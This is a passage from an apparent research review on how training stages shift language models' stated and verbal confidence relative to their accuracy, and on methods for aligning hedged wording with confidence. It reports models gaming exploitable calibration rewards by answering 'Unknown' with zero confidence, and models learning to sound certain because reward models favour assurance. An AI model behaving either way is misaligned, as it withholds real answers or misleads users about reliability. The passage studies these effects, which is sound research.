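| The model learns more history | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

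When the certainty expressed in the model's wording and the model's confidence both rise to 0.90, the average gap between them disappears. A researcher who used only confidence to measure what the model knows would report an improvement, but readers would be worse off because the model is still wrong half the time and now sounds certain.

### What a fair comparison needs

To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, a researcher needs matched checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved before and after a stage of training. Comparing last year's model with this year's isn't enough, because the two may also differ in size and training data. Some open projects, such as Tülu 3, publish a checkpoint for every stage.

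Both checkpoints should answer the same questions, but it is hard to give them the same prompt. A fine-tuned model normally receives text in a chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's messages from the model's. A base model usually needs a few worked examples instead. If the fine-tuned model then sounds more certain, the template could be the reason. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) addressed this by testing three versions of each model: the base model, the fine-tuned model with the base model's plain prompt, and the fine-tuned model with its chat template.

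The coders should not know which answers are correct or which checkpoint wrote them. An opening such as "Certainly!" would often identify the fine-tuned model, so the coders should see only the sentences that make the claim. The researcher also needs to measure both confidence and accuracy, since fine-tuning can change them by different amounts.

Finally, the answers should be in the model's ordinary wording. Most studies instead ask the model to give its confidence as a number. A model that reports 90 per cent confidence when asked might otherwise have written "I think" or not hedged at all. None of the studies below meets all of these conditions.

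### Two studies with opposite results

Zhang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, having each model rate its own confidence from 0 to 10.

| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of the stated rating | 0.191 | 0.287 | Below 0.001 |
| Distance between the rating and the answer's probability | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.044 |
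| Correlation between the rating and the answer's probability | 0.118 | 0.172 | 0.054 |

The instruction-tuned models' ratings predicted accuracy less well and were somewhat further from their token probabilities. The correlation was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The distance measures only the size of the mismatch, so it doesn't show whether the increase came from overclaiming or underclaiming.

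Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence. They tested 23 models from five families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The models stated their confidence either as a percentage or as a hedge, which the researchers converted to a probability using native speakers' ratings. But instruction tuning worsened calibration for confidence estimated from token probabilities or repeated sampling, although it generally made correct answers easier to tell from incorrect ones.

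The prompts could explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues gave their base models two worked examples containing confidence ratings, and gave their tuned models format instructions in a system prompt. In a separate test, they found that very high ratings in the examples raised the models' own ratings, so the base models' low calibration error may be partly due to the examples. Terranova and colleagues asked for a percentage without giving examples, and a base model is unlikely to continue such a prompt with a meaningful number. They attribute the improvement after tuning to the models' better ability to follow instructions and produce structured output.

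The tasks differed too. Zhang and colleagues included judgements about grammar and paraphrase, while Terranova and colleagues used factual questions with four options.

### When underclaiming becomes overclaiming

The choice of measure may matter even more. Calibration error treats underclaiming and overclaiming alike, so it can fall when a model goes from underclaiming heavily to overclaiming a little. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) includes enough detail to check this. They tested three matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

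The table gives the changes from base to tuned model in percentage points. The signed gap is average stated confidence minus accuracy.

| Model and questions | Change in stated confidence | Change in accuracy | Signed gap, base → tuned | Calibration error, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Easy | +10.8 | +1.0 | −31.0 → −21.2 | 35.3 → 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | +8.9 | −0.1 | −12.0 → −3.0 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
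| Qwen2.5 7B, CommonsenseQA | +11.6 | −2.7 | −57.8 → −43.5 | 59.1 → 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Easy | +17.2 | +3.3 | −3.5 → +10.4 | 10.8 → 11.9 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | +6.6 | +0.1 | +25.3 → +31.8 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Mistral 7B, CommonsenseQA | +44.3 | +11.8 | −9.5 → +23.0 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | +41.2 | 0.0 | −33.0 → +8.2 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +43.6 | +4.3 | −15.9 → +23.4 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
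| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | +44.3 | +5.1 | −24.0 → +15.2 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

Stated confidence rose by more than accuracy in all nine comparisons, so the signed gap moved towards overclaiming. Calibration error still fell in six of them. For example, Llama's accuracy on ARC-Easy was unchanged by tuning, but its stated confidence went from 33 points too low to 8 points too high, and its calibration error fell by about three-quarters.

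This pattern could reconcile the two studies. If the base models that Terranova and colleagues tested mostly stated too little confidence, tuning could have raised their stated confidence and brought it closer to their accuracy. Terranova and colleagues found some underclaiming, including stated confidence below 25 per cent on questions with four options, where a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. But they didn't report signed gaps for base and tuned models, so this explanation remains a guess.

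Overclaims and underclaims can cancel out in an average signed gap, as in the Tay Bridge example. After tuning, Qwen's average stated confidence on MMLU was only 3 points below its accuracy, but its calibration error was still about 30 points.

The same results allow a rough comparison between stated confidence and token probabilities, because calibration error is always at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy. On MMLU, base Llama's token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.5 points and its accuracy was 64.1 per cent, so its average probability must have been between 63.6 and 64.6 per cent. Tuned Llama had an error of 5.9 points and an accuracy of 68.4 per cent, which puts its average probability between 62.5 and 74.3 per cent. The base model stated an average confidence of 48.2 per cent, about 16 points below its average token probability. The tuned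 model stated 91.8 per cent, between 17 and 30 points above its average. In this case tuning turned underclaiming into overclaiming, whether stated confidence is compared with accuracy or with token probabilities.

Proskurina and colleagues took the answer with the highest probability, put it into a second prompt and asked the model for the probability that it was correct, as a number between 0 and 1. They did not study ordinary wording, and we may not learn much about how a base model would word an answer from its reply to that prompt.

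### Rating wrong answers as well

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence, and found that fine-tuning made the stated confidence less well calibrated in all six models they tested. When they asked for percentages, the average calibration error was 0.39 for the base models. For the fine-tuned models, it was 0.55 with a plain prompt and 0.61 with the chat template.

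These errors are so large partly because the models had to rate their confidence in all four options of every question, three of which were wrong. Suppose a model is right on 75 per cent of questions and reports 90 per cent confidence in any answer it is shown. Its calibration error is 0.15 if it rates only the answers it chose, but 0.65 if it rates every option, because only a quarter of the options are correct. The test therefore measures how readily a model endorses a wrong answer, which matters when a user suggests one, but its results aren't directly comparable with those from tests of the model's own choices.

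The researchers also asked the models to rate identical answers placed in either the model's turn or the user's turn. Ratings averaged 18 percentage points higher for answers in the model's turn when the models gave percentages, and 27 points higher when they chose from a scale of "very low" to "very high". A fair comparison of checkpoints therefore has to keep the answer in the same turn.

When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead measured confidence by token probabilities, fine-tuning with a plain prompt added 0.13 to the average calibration error, and the chat template added another 0.03. By this measure, most of the increase came from the training itself.

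### How training raises a model's confidence

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed token probabilities through the four published stages of Tülu 3, which starts from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each checkpoint 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as near-certain if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. (They used the geometric mean, so a three-token answer exactly at the cut-off has a total probability of about 0.86.)

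| Stage | Near-certain answers, as a share of all questions | Near-certain errors | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8% | 63 | 4% |
| After instruction tuning | 14.4% | 258 | 8% |
| After preference training | 24.1% | 621 | 12% |
| After rewards for correct answers | 28.5% | 852 | 13% |

After fine-tuning, the number of near-certain errors rose more than thirteenfold. The model gave about four times as many near-certain answers, and the share that were wrong about tripled. Most of the additional near-certain answers were still correct.

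If the wording had stayed the same, the rise in confidence would have reduced any overclaiming measured against token probabilities. Errors would have counted as more "faithful", because a flat statement of a wrong answer would match the model's confidence in it. Repeated sampling might not reveal the problem either. Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers per question and report that 68 per cent of the fine-tuned models' near-certain errors recurred.

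Even after preference training, the model's hidden states kept some information about which answers were wrong. The researchers trained probes on middle-layer hidden states from 2,000 near-certain correct answers and 2,000 near-certain errors, and the probes separated the two with an AUROC of roughly 0.77 to 0.81. A researcher who measured status with such a probe might see little change where token probabilities show a large one.

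Fine-tuning can also distort the measurement by changing the length of an answer. In a second series of checkpoints, based on Mistral 7B, near-certain errors fell from 186 to 13 after instruction tuning. The tuned model answered in full sentences, and this lowered the average probability because ordinary words such as "The" and "official" have several plausible alternatives. But with a cut-off of 0.80, the tuned model had slightly more confident errors than the base model. Measuring only the tokens that give the answer would avoid this distortion.

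Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the model's weights, its learned internal numbers, cause most of the rise in near-certain errors. Their own comparison supports this less than they suggest. Base Llama 3 made 18 such errors, the tuned model made 108 with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template made 637. Only about 15 per cent of the rise therefore remained without the template. The share was 34 per cent for Qwen3 8B and 51 per cent for Mistral 7B. The model presumably learned to respond to the template this way during fine-tuning, so training could still be the ultimate cause. In either case, people who use the chat version get both the tuned weights and the template.

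The paper also contains incompatible accuracy figures. In one set of results, Mistral's accuracy fell from 52.3 to 41.6 per cent after tuning. In another, it rose from 28.5 to 38.2 per cent on one group of questions and from 45.1 to 59.6 per cent on the other. Near-certain errors rose in both sets, but the conflicting accuracy figures are a poor basis for calculating how the gap between confidence and accuracy changed.

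### Why rewards concentrate probability

A simple calculation shows why training with rewards could have this effect. Suppose a model meets many questions of one kind, and that answer A is correct for 60 per cent of them and answer B for 40 per cent. The model has no way of telling which are which. If developers train it to predict the correct answers, it does best by giving A a probability of 0.6. If they give it one point for each correct answer, and it chooses A with probability q, its expected reward is:

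0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Suppose fine-tuning rewards a model for correct answers, and A is the correct answer to 60 per cent of a set of similar questions. Always answering A earns the most reward, so repeated sampling would give the model a confidence of 1 on questions it gets right only 60 per cent of the time. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits this effect.

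*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an experiment that fits the calculation. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, in three ways on the same data. After training to predict example answers, the model had a calibration error of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. After reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers, the calibration error was 0.135. That was slightly better than before training, but only because accuracy had risen closer to the model's confidence, which was still too high. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) produced a similar pattern and an AUROC of 0.785. The effect of fine-tuning therefore depends on what the training rewards. The training data covered the same tasks as the tests and included practice at evaluating answers, so ordinary instruction tuning may not achieve a calibration error as low as 0.034.

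DPO trains a model to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, and its standard form rewards widening that difference without limit. Huang and colleagues tested whether this causes overconfidence by capping the difference. Over several passes through the data, the cap reduced errors made with near certainty by up to 35 per cent compared with standard DPO. This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of published checkpoints, because the two versions differed only in the training objective.

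In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) explains how reinforcement learning changes a model's token probabilities. When a model earns a reward for a token it sampled, training makes that token more likely in the same context and also affects other contexts, to the extent that the model represents them similarly. In the two small models Tomihari examined, the average cosine similarity between these representations was 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction, so a reward for one token can make it more likely in many contexts. Since models mostly sample tokens they already favour, Tomihari argues, rewards tend to strengthen existing preferences. In his experiments, the probabilities for the first token of the answer did become more concentrated during reinforcement learning.

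The theory describes the effects of single rewarded samples, and these effects can cancel out on average. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and both earn the same reward. Sampling the first answer raises its score by an amount proportional to 0.3, and sampling the second lowers the first one's score by an amount proportional to 0.7. The average effect is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. For confidence to rise systematically, either rewards must be higher for answers that are already more probable under the model, or chance must push training in one direction. Rewards for correct answers often meet the first condition, because a reasonably capable model's most probable answer is more likely than the others to be correct.

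### Reasoning training and hesitant wording

Fine-tuning can also lower decisiveness. Gani and colleagues compared instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with versions of the same underlying models that other researchers had trained on long reasoning traces. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and covered mathematics and science. The table shows the signed gaps on AIME and on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

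| Model and questions | Decisiveness, instruction-tuned → reasoning-trained | Gap using RCC | Gap using DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 0.79 → 0.63 | −0.09 → −0.25 | +0.02 → −0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 0.80 → 0.46 | −0.04 → −0.43 | +0.07 → −0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.97 → 0.75 | +0.03 → −0.18 | +0.01 → −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SuperGPQA | 0.96 → 0.58 | +0.05 → −0.34 | +0.05 → −0.24 |

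Reasoning training produced underclaiming in every case under both confidence estimators. For Llama on SuperGPQA, decisiveness fell by 0.34 while confidence under RCC rose by 0.05, so nearly all of the change in the gap came from the wording. The reasoning-trained models questioned and corrected themselves more often, but their confidence did not fall to match. They may have learned to write "Wait" and "maybe" because those words were common in DeepSeek-R1's traces.

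Comparing these scores with accuracy could lead to a different conclusion. Gani and colleagues did not report accuracy for these models, but DeepSeek-R1-8B, another reasoning model of about the same size, answered 40 per cent of the SuperGPQA questions correctly. If the reasoning-trained Llama did about as well, its decisiveness of 0.46 was close to its accuracy, and its confidence of 0.89 was far too high.

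The scores also measure reasoning traces, not answers addressed to a user. A model can fill several pages with doubts and then write "The answer is C" without a hedge, so someone who reads only the answer would not see the underclaiming.

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, had a different effect. Gani and colleagues compared two reasoning models built on the same 8-billion-parameter base: Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-R1-8B, which learned from an updated version of DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B had very high confidence under DeepConf and much less decisive wording. The distilled model was less confident and more decisive, which brought the two scores together. On expert-level questions, its faithfulness score was 0.785, compared with 0.546 for Qwen3-8B. (The score is a version of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model actually uses.)

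Models trained on traces from the DeepSeek-R1 family used more hesitant wording than the instruction-tuned Llama, which wrote very decisively, but less hesitant wording than Qwen3-8B, which was already a hesitant reasoning model. In both cases, training on the traces may have shifted the wording towards their style.

The distilled model was more decisive and more confident than its teacher, the full DeepSeek-R1, but less accurate. Despite these differences, the two had almost the same faithfulness score on SuperGPQA, 0.766 and 0.769.

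### Whether raters and reward models prefer certainty

Concentrated probabilities don't explain why a model would choose firmer words. The usual explanation is that raters in preference training favour assured answers. Developers often train a reward model to predict the raters' choices, then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The language model can learn the raters' preference for assured answers this way.

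In 2024, *Relying on the Unreliable* drew attention to language models' reluctance to express uncertainty. A 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, as summarised by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often favoured high-confidence responses, whether or not they were correct. A language model trained on such rewards could score higher by sounding confident without becoming more accurate.

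Other reward signals increase hedging instead. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, before and after DPO training on replies rated by a language model rather than a person. Across three sets of test questions, "appears to be", "possibly", "seems to be", "suggests" and their variants occurred 1,497 times before the training and 3,045 times afterwards. The share of replies with at least one hedge also rose.

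This is one of the few comparisons of natural wording before and after a single stage of training, and it shows that preference training doesn't always make models sound more certain. The researchers think the model picked up the judge's preference for hedging. The counts don't show whether the model added the new hedges to the descriptions that were more likely to be wrong, so the gap could have narrowed or changed direction.

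A model can also learn to hedge systematically because hedging raises its score. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a reward for image captions that penalises too many hedges to prevent this. The limit is higher for longer captions. Each hedge over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39 per cent. The rule changes how certain the model sounds without checking what it knows, so a justified "possibly" over the limit lowers the reward as much as an unnecessary one.

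The claim that human feedback teaches models to sound certain goes beyond what these measurements show. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that raters reward fluent, complete answers and penalise admissions of ignorance, so models learn to assert things without adequate grounds. One of his examples is a chatbot that gave the current time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM and, when challenged, said it had no access to the time.

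The example shows an overclaim, but it can't show that human feedback caused it. A base model might also give a time, because text that follows such a question usually contains one. DeVilling also writes that human preference signals do not encode truth at all, which is too strong, since raters can recognise many errors and mark them down. It is more defensible to say that raters reward assurance when they can't check a claim. One could test this by showing raters the same answers with and without "I think", using both questions they can check and questions they can't.

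*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured whether the output of two Llama models became more indifferent to the truth after training with human feedback, and concluded that it did. But indifference to truth is different from certainty. A model selling a vitamin pill could write "This may support your wellbeing" whether or not it had any evidence that the pill worked. That sentence would get a low decisiveness score and still be indifferent to the truth. The study is therefore more relevant to whether models' claims follow their evidence than to whether human feedback makes their wording firmer.

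When models aren't asked how confident they are, they give most of their wrong answers without a hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their correct ones. Hedging therefore distinguished wrong answers from correct ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. When a question left out essential context, the models usually either asked for it or answered as though nothing was missing. Only 27 of 471 answers to these questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first. Measuring how much of this comes from fine-tuning would require counting the hedges in the base models' answers to the same questions.

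### Fewer medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers show change over a longer period. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, split equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They searched the answers for phrases warning that the output was no substitute for professional advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to 0.97 per cent in 2025 for language models, and from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025 for models that interpret images.

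These are successive generations of models, not matched checkpoints. Developers changed the training text, model size and fine-tuning over those years, and the figures can't separate the effects. Accuracy may also have improved, in which case the gap between wording and accuracy could have narrowed even as the disclaimers disappeared.

A disclaimer also differs from a hedge. "I'm not a doctor, but this is ringworm" expresses no doubt about the diagnosis and disclaims only the professional authority to make it. The diagnosis would get the same decisiveness score without the disclaimer. Models now give medical answers with fewer reminders that they lack a doctor's standing. This decline is evidence about the other part of epistemic status, the right to make a claim.

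## Training and prompting models to match wording to confidence

Ordinary fine-tuning changes how certain a model sounds as a side effect. Researchers have also tried to change it deliberately by instructing models, training them on hedged answers, rewarding accurate confidence ratings and editing their activations. Several of these experiments measure faithfulness with cMFG. A model that attaches "about even" to every answer can score about 0.75 on cMFG, so a rise towards that level doesn't prove that the model is hedging the right answers.

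### Telling the model to reflect

Prompting is the easiest method because it doesn't require changing the model. *MetaFaith* tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. With no instruction about uncertainty, the models' average cMFG scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Asking them to express uncertainty helped, but no single wording worked best for every model. The researchers also tried twelve more elaborate prompts, including personas, worked examples and promised rewards, and the highest average for any model was 0.66.

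In their own method, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet receives a "master" prompt and writes a system prompt for the target model, following one of three strategies. The first tells the target model to write down thoughts about its own confidence before answering. The second describes it as an agent that is good at sensing how sure it is. The third, which was the most successful, adds examples of hedges to that description. To check whether the exact wording mattered, the researchers generated 20 prompts for each strategy, and the prompts within each strategy worked about equally well.

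They also tried the hedge examples without the description. These are the cMFG scores on PopQA, with a range where prompts from the two writers gave different averages:

| Model | Plain request to hedge | Hedge examples only | Hedge examples and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
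| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The researchers call the description a crucial part of the method, but about half to three-quarters of the gain came from the hedge examples alone. No score in the table is above 0.75, so the models could have achieved much of this gain by sounding less certain about everything. People preferred the new answers to those from the plain request 83 per cent of the time, though they could like a hedged answer without knowing how confident the model was in it.

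The same prompts also improved cMFG on other tasks, including mathematics, science and common-sense questions, with little change in accuracy. When Gani and colleagues gave reasoning models the most successful kind of prompt, accuracy rose but average faithfulness barely changed under any of their three confidence estimators. They scored the reasoning and not the final answer, so the prompt might still have changed the sentence a user reads.

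Simply asking a model to hedge when unsure helps some models much more than others. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* reports that on SimpleQA, this request raised the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4's wording from 0.62 to 0.82, but GPT-5's only from 0.50 to 0.53. These figures count a refusal as zero confidence, so a model could also improve its AUROC by declining questions it would have got wrong.

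Prompts that aim to match confidence to accuracy can make faithfulness worse. *MetaFaith* tested one such prompt, Fact-and-Reflection, which has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence. Scores fell from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.17 and 0.29. Part of this drop probably comes from the metric. If all ten confidence bins contained answers, even the worst possible wording would score at least 0.2, so the lowest results suggest that some bins were empty.

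### Training a model on its own hedged answers

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) builds training data from a model's own answers. Suppose a model is asked ten times when the first Tay Bridge collapsed, and it answers 1879 seven times and 1878 three times. The confidence assigned to each answer is the fraction of the other nine that agree with it, which is 6/9 (0.67) for 1879 and 2/9 (0.22) for 1878.

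They then convert each number into a phrase, using a scale based on research into how people interpret such phrases. A confidence of 0.67 becomes "likely" and 0.22 becomes "unlikely". The training data for this question would contain seven sentences such as "It is likely that the bridge collapsed in 1879" and three such as "It is unlikely that the bridge collapsed in 1878". The model learns to reproduce these sentences. Each date appears as often as it did in the model's original answers, so the training should change the model's wording but not its preference between the dates.

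The researchers did this with 5,654 questions from PopQA. In one version, another model worked the hedge into the sentence. In the other, they added a fixed phrase such as "It is likely." to the end. The table shows cMFG on PopQA questions kept out of the training data.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | Trained, hedge woven in | Trained, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
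| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The model's score of 0.78 is only slightly above what it could get by always saying "about even", but its hedges ranged from "impossible" to "certain". If it had assigned those same hedges to its answers at random, it would have scored about 0.63, assuming evenly spread confidence. Its higher actual score is good evidence that its choice of hedge carries information about its confidence.

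The improvement also carried over to two other sets of short factual questions. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, up from 0.53 on both. Training it with a different list of hedges worked just as well. Eikema and colleagues did not test long answers or conversations.

Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points compared with the same model under its ordinary prompt. The loss was larger, up to 6.9 points, compared with the untrained model when asked to hedge. These figures may understate the loss, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. For example, "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed it" would count as correct for a film that Woody Allen directed.

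This matters because the trained model often wrote such sentences. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." On PopQA, 73 per cent of its answers used "impossible", "almost impossible", "unlikely" or "somewhat doubtful". A person with so little idea of the answer would normally say "I don't know" or "At a guess, Bryan Elsley". The metric treats "It is almost impossible that he directed it" as a faithful expression of low confidence because the model rarely gives his name, but a reader would probably take it as a firm claim that somebody else did.

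### Training on sentences that other models wrote

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* aims for more varied phrasing. The researchers had Qwen3-8B answer each of 200 SimpleQA questions ten times, then used the semantic entropy of its answers to sort the questions into five levels of confidence. GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote sentences at each level, such as "I'm pretty sure Ken Noda was 20 when he got the White House invitation." This gave 8,000 question-sentence pairs for fine-tuning.

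The table compares the wording of Qwen3-8B's answers with their accuracy, before and after training. Lower calibration error and higher AUROC are better.

| Condition | SimpleQA calibration error | SimpleQA AUROC | Natural Questions calibration error | Natural Questions AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
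| After fine-tuning, ordinary prompt | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |

Fine-tuning helped on both datasets, including Natural Questions, which was not used for the fine-tuning. On SimpleQA, however, asking the model to hedge before any fine-tuning worked better, and the fine-tuned model was still very badly calibrated.

A flaw in the training sentences may explain part of this. The researchers gave the writing models the correct answer to each question, but set the strength of the hedge by how consistently Qwen answered. If Qwen answered 1878 every time it was asked about the Tay Bridge, the training sentence would state 1879 with high confidence, teaching Qwen both a new date and certainty about it. Eikema and colleagues avoid this by hedging the model's own answers, including the wrong ones.

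Yona and colleagues describe a related problem they call the "bootstrapping paradox". A training set is fixed, but the right hedge depends on what the model knows at the time. An example that teaches a model to write "I don't know" becomes misleading once the model has learned the fact. Even examples built from a model's own answers would need replacing if later training changed its confidence in those answers.

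### Why a squared penalty favours honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can avoid fixed examples by rewarding a model for the confidence it reports now. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, rewarding correct answers alone encourages guessing. A wrong guess earns nothing, but neither does admitting ignorance. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore adds a penalty for badly judged confidence. The model reasons about the question, then gives an answer and a confidence c from 0 to 1:

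reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. If the true chance of a correct answer is p, the average penalty is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only (c − p)² depends on the confidence the model reports, and it is smallest when c equals p. A model with a 0.7 chance of being right does best by reporting 0.7:

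| Reported confidence | Average penalty when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

Squaring is essential here. If the penalty were the plain distance between c and y, a model with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1. The model would then minimize its average penalty by claiming certainty about any answer more likely right than wrong.

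### When giving up earns more

The remaining part of the penalty, p(1 − p), can also reward a model for giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. It is 0.21 when p is 0.7 but zero when p is 0, so a model can easily avoid it by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The point for a correct answer removes this incentive. If a model has a chance p of answering correctly, trying its best and reporting its confidence honestly scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. That is 0.49 when p is 0.7 and 0.09 when p is 0.3. Giving up scores 0, so trying is better whenever the model has any chance of being right.

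Doubling the penalty changes the average reward to p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one-half. With a 0.3 chance of success, trying earns −0.12 on average, while giving up still earns 0.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to exploit such rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on questions that require combining facts from several documents, after removing two documents at random from each. The hard questions are those for which the missing documents mattered most. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

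| Reward during training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correct answers with the Brier penalty | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correct answers with twice the Brier penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about one-sixth of its correct answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. By the end of training, models with exploitable rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A logarithmic penalty reduced accuracy on the hard questions further, to 2.0 per cent. In theory, a model trained with that penalty earns more reward on average by giving such an answer whenever its chance of success is below about 65 per cent.

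An exploitable reward doesn't always do harm. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty barely affected accuracy, even on hard problems that the model got right only a third of the time. On another set, accuracy fell almost to zero at every level of difficulty. The theory identifies which rewards are safe, but it doesn't predict when a model will learn to exploit an unsafe one. The experiments used small models, with roughly two to four billion parameters.

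With the single Brier penalty, the reported confidence closely matched accuracy on mathematics problems. But the model reports its confidence as a number, and still has to learn when to write "probably" in an ordinary answer. The reward also trains the model to match its confidence to its accuracy, not to the consistency of its replies. It should therefore learn to report low confidence in a mistake that it makes consistently, if it can recognise the kind of question that leads to such mistakes.

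### Editing the activations behind a hedge

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, changed wording without retraining the model. They asked models questions with a prompt that encouraged hedging, had a larger model score how uncertain each answer sounded, and collected the questions with the most and least hedged answers. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the question and subtracted one average from the other:

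r = average activation before hedged answers − average activation before certain answers

Adding the vector r, scaled to a length of 1, to the model's activations made its answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more certain. The activations come from the question, before the model writes any of its answer, so by then the model has already computed something about how tentative it will sound.

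To match wording to confidence, Ji and colleagues first use a detector to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. They then add r in proportion to the mismatch:

amount added = semantic uncertainty − uncertainty of the wording

Semantic uncertainty is the semantic entropy of repeated answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If it is 0.8 and the wording has an uncertainty of 0.3, the adjustment is the difference, 0.5, subject to a maximum. If the wording is already more uncertain than the answers, the adjustment is zero, so the method can reduce overclaiming but not underclaiming.

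These are averages over three sets of short factual questions, in percentages of all questions:

| Model | Wrong and sounding certain | Wrong in total | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
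| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

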